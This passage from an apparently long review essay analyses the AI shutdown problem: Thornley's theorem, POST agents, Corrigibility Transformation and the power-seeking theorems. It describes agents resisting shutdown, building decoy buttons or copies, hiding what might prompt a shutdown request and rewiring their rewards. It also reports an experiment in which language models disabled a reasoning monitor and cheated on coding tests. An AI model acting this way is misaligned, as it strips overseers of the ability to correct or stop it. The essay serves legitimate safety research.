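- Option set independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what other options it has.
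- Backward induction: the agent predicts what it would choose or receive at the next step, and evaluates its present actions accordingly.
- Indifference to attempted button manipulation: if two courses of events differ only in whether the agent tried to manipulate the button, it is indifferent between them.
- Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries: moving probability between two prospects that the agent is indifferent between leaves it indifferent.
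- Transitivity, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.
- Better chances: the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower chance of X, with Y otherwise.

Under these conditions, an agent that cares whether the button is pressed will reliably try to cause or prevent the press, whichever it prefers.

Suppose again that staying on is worth 10 and being off is worth 4. The chance that the shutdown button is pressed is 0.5 if the agent leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it tries to prevent a press and 0.9 if it tries to cause one. Trying to prevent a press has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, compared with 7 for leaving the button alone and 4.6 for trying to cause a press. If being off is worth 9.99, prevention is still best, at 9.999 against 9.995 for leaving the button alone. The three actions tie if being off is worth exactly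 10, and at 10.01 the agent tries to cause a press.

The theorem requires the direction of the preference but not these numbers. It assumes neither completeness nor continuity, so an agent that isn't an expected-utility maximiser can still try to cause or prevent the pressing of the button. The theorem doesn't apply to utility indifference because, as Thornley notes, utility indifference violates option set independence. Its correction makes the value of being off depend on what else the agent could have obtained.

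In practice, manipulating the button takes time and energy, which gives an agent some reason to leave it alone. In another theorem, which does assume completeness, Thornley shows that this reason is weak for patient agents. Take an agent that discovers facts and would give up 50 facts today to find 101 tomorrow. Suppose it is indifferent between shutting down tonight and shutting down after another day in which it finds nothing. By transitivity, it prefers finding nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today and then shutting down. It is therefore willing to spend today preventing shutdown instead of finding facts. More patient agents will give up more to stay on, but impatient agents aren't very useful.

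### Ties and gaps

With complete preferences, ties between being on and being off are rare. Thornley considers six short lives and six long ones. Within each group, the agent discovers between zero and five facts, and it prefers discovering more. Each short life can then tie with at most one long life, so at most 6 of the 36 short-long pairs are ties. In at least 30 pairs, the agent has a preference about when it shuts down, which gives it a reason to interfere with the button.

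An agent with preferential gaps can lack a preference in all 36 pairs. If the value of continuing to run rises from 10 to 1,000, an agent that was indifferent only because the value was 10 will start preventing the button from being pressed. An agent with a large enough gap still has no preference between continuing to run and being off, and by the better-chances condition it also has no preference between preventing the press and leaving the button alone.

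Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, turns this into a design. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, written as a sequence of states and actions, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. An agent has Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, if

1. it has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and
2. it has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

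Thornley drops the assumption that the agent's preferences are complete. The money pumps for incomplete preferences still apply in principle, and Thornley relies on the agent sticking to a plan to avoid them.

An agent can lack a preference between early and late shutdown and still interfere with the button. In this design, lacking a preference means choosing at random, so an agent that saw its options as certain early shutdown and certain late shutdown would sometimes resist. Thornley replies that competent agents won't face such choices, because they will never be completely certain when shutdown will come. Whether they resist or allow it, there will be some probability of shutdown at every possible time.

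The next step uses a principle about paying to change the odds. Someone who wins an ice cream at the spin of a wheel, and has no preference between the flavours, won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Likewise, a POST agent won't pay to shift probability from one length of life to another. Thornley calls this Neutrality and illustrates it with an agent that cares only about paperclips:

| Action | If shut down early | If shut down late | Expected paperclips |
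|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the rows one length at a time, and it allows shutdown because doing so gives it one more paperclip whenever shutdown comes. This works even though its goal has nothing to do with what people want.

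Neutrality keeps the agent from resisting shutdown only when resisting would mean giving up something it wants. If the most convenient site for a paperclip factory is on top of the only shutdown button, the agent will build there. Thornley suggests installing several separate buttons, but the agent won't maintain them, because repairing a button uses resources and only makes early shutdown more likely, and Neutrality rules out that trade. POST therefore shares this weakness with utility indifference, though Thornley is trying to solve only the shutdown problem, not all of corrigibility, which includes repairing safety measures.

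### What POST costs

Neutrality alone often leaves an agent without guidance. If one action earns a dollar now and another earns three dollars later, the first is better if shutdown comes early and the second is better if it comes late. Thornley therefore uses transitivity and a weak form of independence to derive a stronger condition, Neutrality+. An agent that satisfies it adds up an action's expected utility given each possible shutdown time, and ignores how likely the action makes each time. It behaves like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down, and it can make long-term investments.

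A neutral agent can also be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that wants to increase its user's bank balance can work or steal. Work earns $1 at first and leaves a 0.99 chance of carrying on to earn another $100. Theft earns $2 at first but leaves only a 0.01 chance of carrying on to earn the same $100. The expected totals are $100 for work and $3 for theft. A neutral agent steals, because theft earns a dollar more whether or not it gets to carry on. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing. That is a fair reply for a theft of $2, but less so for irreversible harm done before the retraining starts.

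Thornley also concedes that neutral agents may manage the news when they lose little by binding themselves in advance. *Corrigibility Transformation* also objects that POST agents treat a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were guaranteed. Because Neutrality+ fixes the weight on each length beforehand, an agent whose shutdown command will work 999 times in 1,000 may still devote much of its effort to the case where the command fails.

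*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) compares neutral agents to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he is better off keeping the money. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley replies that the analogy assumes a preference for staying out of jail, and a POST agent has no corresponding preference for a longer life. Lacking that preference makes the agent consistent, but its user still loses $97 in expectation. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how likely machines are to resist shutdown without POST, which Thorstad thinks nobody has established.

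### Does a shutdown request change the choice?

Thorstad's main objection to the 2024 theorem is that it describes an agent nobody has yet asked to shut down. A request can change what an agent prefers. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something it finds on a walk than drop it, but prefers to drop it once told to. Thorstad adds a stage to the model in which a person may first request shutdown, and argues that the request changes two things.

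The first is what the agent believes. A shutdown request is evidence that continuing to run could be disastrous. Suppose the agent assigns a value of 10 to continuing to run, 4 to being off and −100 to a catastrophe. Once it thinks the probability of catastrophe is above about 5.5 per cent, the expected value of continuing falls below 4 and the agent prefers to be off. The theorem still holds, but it now predicts that the agent will try to bring about its own shutdown. Thorstad accepts that result, because his version of the problem concerns only agents that are about to cause an existential catastrophe, and he sees no harm in such agents encouraging people to stop them.

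The request also becomes part of the history that the agent evaluates. An agent that cares about human preferences may be indifferent to touching a button in ordinary circumstances, but not after someone has asked it to shut down. It then violates the third assumption, indifference to attempted button manipulation, so the theorem no longer applies.

In Thornley's defence, the change in beliefs helps only if the agent also thinks the catastrophe is bad. A paperclip maximiser may learn from the request that people expect a disaster, but it has no reason to avoid a disaster that leaves the factories running. Some researchers hope that a machine will defer to people if it is uncertain about what they want, but this also requires the machine to care what they want.

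Thornley also anticipated the idea of making agents averse to manipulating the button. An agent trained not to block access to the button might still mislead people about its behaviour, build a decoy button or create copies that ignore the real one. Training against each trick might produce a set of separate aversions rather than a general one. Even a general aversion might be too weak when the agent meets an unusually good opportunity.

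Thorstad replies that developers need this specific aversion only if the agent is otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, and that this is a much stronger claim than saying alignment is imperfect. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that sometimes disobeys its owner but is in no danger of eating them. This is a good criticism of using the theorem alone to predict catastrophe, but a weaker one of Thornley's advice to engineers, who want some assurance that an agent will shut down even if its training went badly.

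Thorstad's second change also has a difficulty. An agent might assign a value of 10 to continuing to run without a shutdown request, 4 to complying with a request and 0 to defying one. It would comply if asked, but it would much rather not be asked, so it has a reason to hide whatever might prompt a request. Thornley's argument then applies one step earlier, to the request instead of the button. To avoid this, the agent must also care about not preventing requests, which again depends on how general its aversion is. The change in beliefs doesn't create this problem, because an agent that shares people's view of the catastrophe would rather be off than cause it, and so wants to hear the warning.

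### Obeying more than one possible instruction

Alex Turner's forum post *Corrigibility can be VNM-incoherent* (2021; VNM stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern) is about changes to an agent's policy rather than shutdown. Turner treats an agent as corrigible if it is willing to let people modify its policy and has no incentive to manipulate them.

This can conflict with a utility function. For example, programmers may tell a machine to make violins or paintings, and the machine could manipulate them into giving the other instruction. To strictly prefer obeying in both cases, it would have to assign violins more utility than paintings when they want violins, and less when they want paintings. No utility function over the products alone can do both. Giving the products equal utility removes the contradiction, but it also removes any reason to obey, and a slightly better price for violins brings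 back the incentive to manipulate.

The contradiction disappears if the machine's utility depends on how the instruction came about. "Violins, as the programmers wished" and "violins, after manipulation" are then different outcomes, and the machine can rank the first above the second while satisfying all four axioms. So the axioms don't rule out corrigibility, but we have to drop the assumption that the machine cares only about the product. This is close to Thornley's assumption that an agent is indifferent to how it handled the button.

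### One reward or five

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that, in a certain class of environments, no single reward can satisfy all five of the requirements that Soares and colleagues set out. The environments are Markov decision processes in which the agent may see only part of the state. They contain three special elements:

- Switching off leads to a state with zero reward for ever.
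- A rewiring action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any ordinary reward.
- Some states are catastrophic for people but still give the agent a positive reward.

An agent in a catastrophic state can keep earning something or switch off and earn nothing, so it has a reason to stay on and an even stronger reason to rewire itself. Suppose ordinary rewards are at most 1 per step, the rewired reward is 3 per step, and the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Ordinary behaviour then earns a discounted total of at most 10, while rewiring earns 27 from the next step onwards.

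Much of this follows from the set-up, which fixes the reward for being off at zero and makes catastrophes rewarding. The proposition shows the danger of rewards that are wrong in these ways, but it doesn't show that every possible single reward must fail in every environment.

Nayebi's alternative gives the agent five separate utilities. In order of priority, they reward deferring to the person, preserving access to the switch, telling the truth, having little irreversible impact and doing the task. Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, after the way dictionaries order words by their first letter, then by their second. A truly lexicographic agent would violate continuity, because no improvement in task performance could compensate for any risk to deference, however small.

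Nayebi's formula, however, is an ordinary weighted sum with large enough differences between the weights. Suppose deference has a weight of 1, the task has a weight of 0.01, and task utilities lie between −10 and 10. Waiting for the person scores +1 on deference and acting without permission scores −1, so waiting gains 2. The task can change the total by at most 0.2, so it can never justify disobedience that is certain to occur. It could justify a small risk of disobedience, since a 5 per cent chance of losing 2 lowers the expected total by only 0.1. Continuity still holds, and the five utilities add up to a single utility function.

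Nayebi drops the condition that the agent be indifferent to how it handled the button. The deference utility rewards waiting regardless of what happens afterwards. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, where the agent can act, wait or switch itself off, every optimal policy waits for the person and sends only truthful messages. That game has no rewiring action, so the theorem doesn't cover the incentive to rewire that makes a single reward fail in the earlier proposition. A further theorem bounds the probability of a safety violation over many rounds when the utilities are learned with some error.

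This design addresses half of Thornley's worry about trained aversions. The weights make the aversion strong enough, but developers still have to teach the agent to recognise deference and switch access in unfamiliar situations. Nayebi describes this remaining task as the ordinary machine-learning problem of data coverage and generalisation. The switch utility also penalises any change in the probability that the switch works so, oddly, repairing a broken switch would score as badly as breaking a working one.

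### Rewarding the machine as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation*, first posted in October 2025, starts from a goal that gives the agent a reason to resist updates and turns it into one that doesn't. An update can be a new goal or a shutdown. The construction has four steps:

1. Give the agent a way to refuse any update at no cost.
2. Predict the long-run value of each action under the original goal, on the assumption that the agent refuses updates.
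3. Pay the agent that predicted value immediately, before the action takes effect, and make it care only about this immediate reward.
4. Add a small bonus if the agent accepts updates.

Suppose a machine can go straight to its task, with a 0.5 chance of a shutdown signal on the way, or first spend 1 to disable the signal. The task is worth 10 and being off is worth 4. With a bonus of 0.1, the values are:

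| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the task, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight to the task, accept shutdown | 7 | 10.1 |
| Disable the signal, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the signal, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the machine goes straight to the task and refuses to shut down. If its designers forbade refusals, it would disable the signal. Under the transformed goal, it goes straight to the task and accepts shutdown. Because it can refuse freely, disabling the signal would waste effort, and the bonus makes accepting better than refusing.

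The paper proves that this works for any goal that doesn't intrinsically value its own preservation, and that performance doesn't suffer before the first update request. The second result assumes that the effects of an action don't depend on the agent's goal. The construction also avoids Thornley's trade-off between patience and shutdown. The agent has no patience, but the predictions that determine its reward take the distant future into account.

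Like Nayebi's design, this one drops indifference to how the agent handled the button, since the bonus depends on accepting updates rather than on their results. It also changes what the agent maximises, because the reward depends on the current situation and the chosen action, not on what happens next. *Corrigibility Transformation* proves that, if the agent has a rich enough set of actions, every goal that is corrigible and lets people interrupt an action partway through must have this property. Such an agent can still choose the same actions as a long-term planner, but it does not itself value future outcomes.

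A test with three language models suggests how this might look in practice. The models had to pass coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, while a monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1 per cent of the time, though they still cheated about 92 per cent of the time. As the theory predicts, the models became willing to be stopped but no more honest. Because only the prompt changed, the result shows that models can follow a description of such a goal, but it doesn't show that training would give them one.

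The guarantee covers only updates sent through channels the designers have chosen, and disrupting those channels must leave the agent at least slightly worse off. As with utility indifference and POST, the agent has no reason to repair a broken channel, because its reward is already calculated as if it refuses every update. To extend the guarantee to new agents that the agent builds, the designers must penalize it for building incorrigible ones, and the proof assumes a known list of the actions that build them.

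## Counting the goals that favour power in Markov decision processes

We can use Thornley's theorem to predict what an agent will do to its shutdown button if we know whether it prefers to stay on. The instrumental convergence thesis is that most goals lead to that preference, and testing it requires a way to count goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) provides one for Markov decision processes with finitely many states. In its model, a goal is a reward function, which gives each state a number that the agent collects at every step it spends there. The agent knows how its world works, always sees which state it is in, and follows a policy that is optimal for its reward function.

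### Measuring power

A policy's discounted visit distribution records how often the agent visits each state from a given starting state, counting a visit *t* steps from now as γᵗ of a visit. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 for a patient agent. The policy's value is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by the discounted visits to that state. The set of visit distributions available from a state *s*, written F(*s*), therefore describes the agent's options there. A permanent off state has only one available distribution, because the agent stays there under every policy. If γ is 0.9, that distribution has 10 discounted visits to the off state and none to any other state.

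Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and define

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

Here R is a reward function, V* is the value of the best policy for R, and E averages over a probability distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent can't control which state it starts in. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

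Suppose a machine can either enter a permanent off state or go to a hub. From the hub it moves to either A, where it makes violins forever, or B, where it makes paintings forever. Let each state's reward be an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The off state then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the hub has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

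These figures depend on the distribution. If the only goal we consider rewards only being off, the off state has more POWER than the hub. To say that the hub is more powerful in general, we need a claim that covers every distribution.

### What "most" means

The orbit of a reward function contains all the reward functions we can get by permuting which state has which reward. In the example, let the start and the hub have a reward of 0, and share out rewards of 10, 5 and 0 among off, A and B. There are six ways to do this. With a discount rate of 0.99, the values are:

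| Reward for being off | Permutations | Value of entering the off state | Value of entering the hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 990 | 490 |
| 5 | 2 | 495 | 980 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 980 |

Four of the six permutations favour the hub. With *n* states behind the hub and distinct rewards, a patient enough agent enters the off state only if that state has the highest reward, which happens in one in every *n* + 1 permutations. So *n*/(*n* + 1) of the permutations favour the hub, or 99 per cent when *n* is 99.

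Turner and colleagues say that an inequality holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members satisfy it strictly as satisfy the strict reverse. They define "most" for distributions over reward functions in the same way. Because they count within each orbit, they don't have to decide how likely one orbit is compared with another, as Tarsney's approach of drawing goals at random from a single distribution requires. But, as they acknowledge in a footnote, each member of an orbit counts once, however unlikely anyone is to build a machine with that goal.

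The count also depends on how patient the agent is. If we lower the discount rate to 0.4, a reward of 5 for being off is worth 3.3 in total, while a reward of 10 that starts one step later is worth 2.7, so just two of the six permutations favour the hub. With these rewards, the drop happens at a discount rate of 0.5.

### The two theorems

F(*s*) contains a copy of F(*s'*) if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every option at *s'* into an option at *s*. The first theorem is that *s* then has at least as much POWER as *s'* for most distributions, at every discount rate.

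The second theorem gives a sense in which actions that preserve options tend to be optimal. Suppose two actions lead into separate regions that the agent can't enter in any other way, and the options after the first action contain a copy of the options after the second. Then the first action is at least as likely to be optimal as the second for most distributions, again at every discount rate.

Both proofs rely on swapping the rewards of paired states. If a reward function makes the smaller region strictly better, the swap reverses that preference, because the larger region now offers at least as much as the smaller one did before, and the smaller region offers no more than the larger one did. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so at least as many reward functions favour the larger region as favour the smaller.

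The machine with the hub doesn't satisfy the conditions of the second theorem, because reaching A or B takes a step longer than switching off. Relabelling the states can't remove that delay, which is why an impatient machine could prefer to be off under four of the six permutations. Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, for which delays don't matter. For any given state, under most reward functions such an agent won't settle there permanently if it has other states to settle in. It can pass through most of these states on its way elsewhere, but it can't leave the off state, so it has to avoid entering it.

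They illustrate this with Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game enters a single "game over" state, whereas a living player can go on to thousands of different patterns of play. Surviving is therefore optimal for most reward functions over the game's states, even though few of those functions resemble the game's usual score.

The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal agents seek it. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3. When rewards are independent and uniform, the first action is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. The state with more POWER gives access to every long-run outcome that the other does, plus one more, but for most goals it is a detour.

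The model also contains only one agent, so POWER does not measure power over people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad objects that the theorems don't support this, because an agent that puts itself in a better position to save whales or help humanity also gains POWER. The theorems are relevant to whether agents would avoid shutdown, but not to whether their goals would lead them to disempower humanity.

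### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove that the result doesn't depend on optimality, which matters because no real system follows an optimal policy in a complicated world. They consider any rule that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and gives the probability of choosing an outcome from a given set. A rule is retargetable from set X to set Y if, whenever a parameter makes X more likely than Y, permuting the parameter makes Y more likely than X. If *n* permutations do this and always produce distinct, permissible parameters, then at least *n* times as many parameters in each orbit favour Y as favour X.

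In their simplified Pac-Man, the player can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and the utilities of these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The table shows how many of the six orders make each result more likely:

| Decision rule | Death more likely | Equally likely | Fruit more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the highest utility | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Pick the lowest utility | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Pick at random, strongly favouring higher utilities | 2 | 0 | 4 |
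| Pick at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Pick at random among all outcomes | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Always die | 6 | 0 | 0 |

All but the last rule are retargetable or never favour death. These rules treat death differently from a fruit only through its utility, so averaged over the six orders, each chooses death exactly a third of the time. An agent that picks outcomes blindly therefore "tends to seek power" in this sense, just as a maximiser does. Because the theorem covers both, it is very general but doesn't show that an agent is trying to stay alive.

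The result also depends on what the parameter describes. At the start of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five possible actions. Turner and Tadepalli suppose that every action except climbing down a ladder is fatal. If a rule scores the actions themselves, most scorings favour one of the other four and the player dies, whereas if it scores where the player ends up, most favour the ladder. Turner and Tadepalli consider the first kind of agent less worrying but also less useful, since people usually want a system that achieves results.

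Turner and Tadepalli suggest that better training methods will be more retargetable. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no change in the rewards could have sent it elsewhere. Suppose a better algorithm can explore the next three rooms and gets points for the items it holds at the end. If a key is worth more than a sword, it may stay in the first room, where there is a key. Swapping the two values makes it leave to fetch the sword. On this view, weak systems fail to resist shutdown partly because they can't learn how, whatever their rewards. This is plausible, but they present it as speculation, and it concerns what training could produce rather than what developers will choose to train.

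### The world and the agent

Some writers on AI risk make the stronger claim that instrumental convergence is a fact about the space of possible plans and doesn't depend on an AI's psychology. Turner has since argued against this, using "psychology" for anything that affects how a system chooses its next action. The world determines which outcomes are possible and what it takes to reach each one, but not which plan the system picks. The last row of the Pac-Man table is an example, because the player that always dies has the same options as the others.

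Turner separates the claim that most goals favour seeking power from the claim that most plans that would achieve some very difficult goal are dangerous. People often confuse the two. The second claim still depends on a system's psychology, even though it counts plans instead of goals, because its force depends on which plans the system is likely to consider and choose. For example, a system that is averse to lying will search differently from one that isn't.

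Suppose the best safe plan has a 60 per cent chance of success and the best dangerous plan has a 90 per cent chance. The 30-point difference is a fact about the world, but whether the system accepts the lower chance for the sake of safety depends on the system. Turner allows that optimising hard for success might produce systems that choose the dangerous plan, but that is a conjecture about training, which the theorems don't model.

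### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, account for training when counting goals. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, which they model as a reward function that may differ from the one its developers used. The training-compatible goals are those for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin is at the end of the level throughout training. The goals of getting the coin and reaching the end therefore fit the training data equally well, and they lead to different behaviour only when someone moves the coin.

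The agent then enters a new state, from which it can shut down or carry on into other unfamiliar states. Since it never visited any of these in training, the training data don't determine their rewards. Krakovna and Kramar take a goal that favours shutdown and swap the reward of the off state with that of a recurrent state, which the agent can keep returning to. The agent can collect the recurrent state's reward on every visit, but the off state's reward only once.

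Suppose being off is worth 10, a workshop is worth 2 per visit, and everything else is worth 0. The agent can reach the workshop in two steps and return to it every two steps after that. With a discount rate of 0.9, it makes about 4.7 discounted visits, counted from the first step, so the workshop is worth about 9.5 and the agent shuts down. Swapping the two values makes being off worth 2 and the workshop worth about 47, so the agent carries on. The swap is guaranteed to have this effect if the discounted number of visits is above 1. Here, that requires a discount rate above about 0.62.

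With *n* recurrent states that meet this condition, each goal that favours shutdown has *n* distinct swapped versions that don't. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the training-compatible goals in each orbit therefore favour avoiding shutdown. If training is equally likely to produce any of them, the agent will probably avoid shutdown. The proof also assumes that rewards are never negative and that the agent can't return from the new states to familiar ones. The argument seems to require that the agent can't reach the new states from familiar ones either. If the agent could have reached the workshop during training, a reward of 10 there might have drawn it away from what it was doing, and the swapped goal would no longer fit the data.

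The assumption about negative rewards matters because the off state gives its reward only once in this version, so the agent's choice depends on where zero is set. In Turner and colleagues' model, the off state gives its reward at every step, like any other state, so adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing. Here, if every reward is positive, a patient enough agent will never shut down while it can keep collecting rewards elsewhere, even if being off has by far the highest reward. It will always shut down if every reward is negative, because that stops the negative rewards. Permuting the rewards makes no difference in either case. Krakovna and Kramar list non-negative rewards among the assumptions they would like to relax. Unless there is an independent reason for putting zero where they do, the near-certainty of avoiding shutdown in this version is an artefact. Letting the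 off state give its reward at every step restores the ordinary count for states in which the agent can stay.

### From a count to a prediction

Turner (2022), in the abstract of a doctoral dissertation, claims that most goals favour avoiding deactivation and concludes that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". Thorstad objects to this inference. An agent acts on the values it has, so we can't directly infer what it will do from facts about permuted versions of those values. Those facts would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the permuted versions, but the theorem gives no reason to think so.

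Thorstad gives the example of someone who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these options at 1 and −100. One of the two permutations of these values favours robbery. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, 18 of the 24 permutations favour a crime. Yet the person was never likely to have had the permuted values, and listing more crimes doesn't make that more likely. Adding harmless options, such as by replacing the off state with a large network of idle states, can distort the count in the other direction.

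The best reply is that the count was meant only for agents whose values we don't know. Turner and colleagues claim only that, without prior information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power. They add that we do have such information, because designers usually try to specify good rewards, but they also suspect that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. On this reading, the theorem identifies what training has to overcome, which is useful but much weaker than a prediction that training will fail.

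Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is a better basis for a prediction, because it excludes goals that training has ruled out. But it still assumes that the remaining goals are equally likely, which Thorstad thinks is implausible. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. The number of bad options hardly affects the chance that they walk away, because they have learned about theft and cruelty from other cases. Trained models also learn general features of situations, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Similarly, a model may have learned enough from other requests to honour a shutdown request in a new setting.

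CoinRun supports this criticism. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. It followed a simple pattern that had worked before, rather than behaving as though training had assigned random rewards to the new states. But the example also shows that an agent can generalise systematically and still pursue something its developers didn't intend. Thorstad accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests or catastrophic risks, and regards this as a separate and more reasonable concern.

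However, the prediction doesn't require the goals to be exactly equally likely. Suppose each goal that favours shutdown is *w* times as likely to emerge from training as each of its *n* swapped versions. The probability that the agent avoids shutdown is then at least *n*/(*n* + *w*). With 99 recurrent states, this lower bound is 99 per cent if *w* is 1, about 91 per cent if *w* is 10, 50 per cent if *w* is 99, and 1 per cent if *w* is 9,801. A large *n* can therefore outweigh a mild tendency for training to produce goals that favour shutdown, but not a strong one.

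Thorstad's snake suggests that *w* could be very large, because learning a general rule favours whole families of goals at once. If a model has learned to stop when people ask, adding more workshops to the new region makes *n* larger without making the model more likely to refuse. If it has learned to finish its task whatever happens, *w* could be far below 1, and the count would understate the danger. *w* depends on the training method and the data, so researchers have to estimate it from how trained models behave when someone tries to shut them down.

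## How the description of states and goals changes the count

Turner and colleagues count goals by permuting rewards among states, so their result depends on what the states are. The same world can give opposite counts if we change what a goal assigns value to, or how finely we divide the world into states.

### Three kinds of goal for one grid of pixels

Turner illustrates the first change with a grid of black and white pixels. At each step, the agent sees the grid through a webcam and chooses one pixel to flip. If it flips pixel 1 on its first move, it "dies", meaning its later moves change nothing. Suppose the grid is two by two and the agent makes four moves in all.

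A goal might assign value only to the final image. This is what matters to a very patient agent in an MDP if it stays in its last state for ever. After flipping pixel 1 the grid freezes, so only one final image is possible. After flipping pixel 2, the agent can reach eight. (Turner counts all 16 images, but every move changes whether the number of black pixels is odd or even, so half of them are out of reach on the last move.)

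A goal might instead assign value to the whole sequence of images, called the observation history. Death still allows only one history. An agent that flips pixel 2 has three moves left, each with four visibly different options, which makes 64 histories.

Finally, a goal might assign value to action-observation histories, which record the agent's moves as well as the images. The image never changes after the agent dies, but the agent still chooses one of four moves at each step, so each of the 64 sequences of moves now counts as a separate history.

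| What the goal assigns value to | Possibilities after pixel 1 (death) | Possibilities after pixel 2 (survival) | Permutations that favour pixel 2 over pixel 1, if all values differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final images | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |
| Observation histories | 1 | 64 | 64/65 |
| Action-observation histories | 64 | 64 | 1/2 |

Each extra move multiplies the number of observation histories by four, but the number of final images never exceeds eight. Turner therefore suggests that an agent with a random utility function over observation histories might be far more dangerous than one with a random reward function over states.

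The proof for the last row uses the same kind of swap as the power-seeking theorems. It pairs each history that starts with pixel 1 with one that starts with pixel 2, and swaps their values. If the best history started with pixel 2 before the swap, the best one afterwards starts with pixel 1, and vice versa. Each utility function that favours survival therefore has a partner that favours death, so neither side has a majority. Turner expects the best policies for such goals to look like random twitching.

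The proof requires a deterministic environment, in which each sequence of moves leads to exactly one history. Turner suspects that chance wouldn't restore an interesting bias, and a small example supports this. Suppose that after pixel 1 the agent picks one of two histories, while after pixel 2 it picks one of two coin tosses, each leading to one of two further histories. If one of the six histories is worth 10 and the rest are worth nothing, pixel 2 is better in four of the six possible arrangements. If two histories are worth 10, pixel 1 is better in nine of the 15 arrangements. The move that is better in most arrangements changes with the values, so neither move is better for most goals in every orbit.

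The proof also requires the agent to have as many moves available after death as before it, but a machine without power makes no moves. If flipping pixel 1 cut the power, only one action-observation history would follow it, and 64 of every 65 permutations would favour survival again. The bias disappears only because the dead agent in this model keeps acting to no effect, which fits a robot with disconnected motors but not one that has been switched off.

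### The same count for preferences

These counts cover utility functions, but Turner shows that they are the same for preference orderings that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Let φ be a permutation of the outcomes, and let φ(L) be the lottery L with its outcomes relabelled by φ. The permuted ordering ranks L below M exactly when the original ordering ranks φ(L) below φ(M). Since the original satisfies the axioms, it has a utility function *u*, and it ranks φ(L) below φ(M) exactly when

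E_L[*u*(φ(*o*))] < E_M[*u*(φ(*o*))],

where *o* is the outcome and the subscript shows which lottery it comes from. The function *u*(φ(*o*)) therefore represents the permuted ordering, which must satisfy the axioms too. Each ordering in the orbit corresponds to one utility function in the orbit of *u*, so a majority among the orderings is also a majority among the functions.

For example, suppose an agent values being off at 10, making violins at 5 and making paintings at 0, so it is indifferent between making violins and a fair coin toss between being off and making paintings. If we swap "off" and "violins", we get an agent that is indifferent between being off and a fair coin toss between making violins and making paintings. Both agents satisfy the axioms, but the second would rather stay on and make violins than be off.

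We therefore can't predict anything about survival from the axioms alone. If the outcomes are final images, eight-ninths of the orderings favour staying alive. If the outcomes are action-observation histories and the agent keeps acting after it dies, half of them do, and knowing that an agent is coherent doesn't help us predict its first move.

Turner describes coherence in the first case as Bayesian evidence that an agent prefers to stay alive. The strength of this evidence depends on what we think incoherent agents do. An agent that tossed a coin between pixel 1 and pixel 2 would survive half the time, so learning that an agent was coherent instead would raise our estimate. But an agent that picked one of the nine final images at random and steered towards it would survive eight times in nine without preferring anything.

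### Does coherence exert any pressure?

Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* shows that any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. For any policy, one such function gives the agent 1 at each step where it does what the policy prescribes for the history so far, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy earns the maximum at every step, even if the policy prescribes only twitching.

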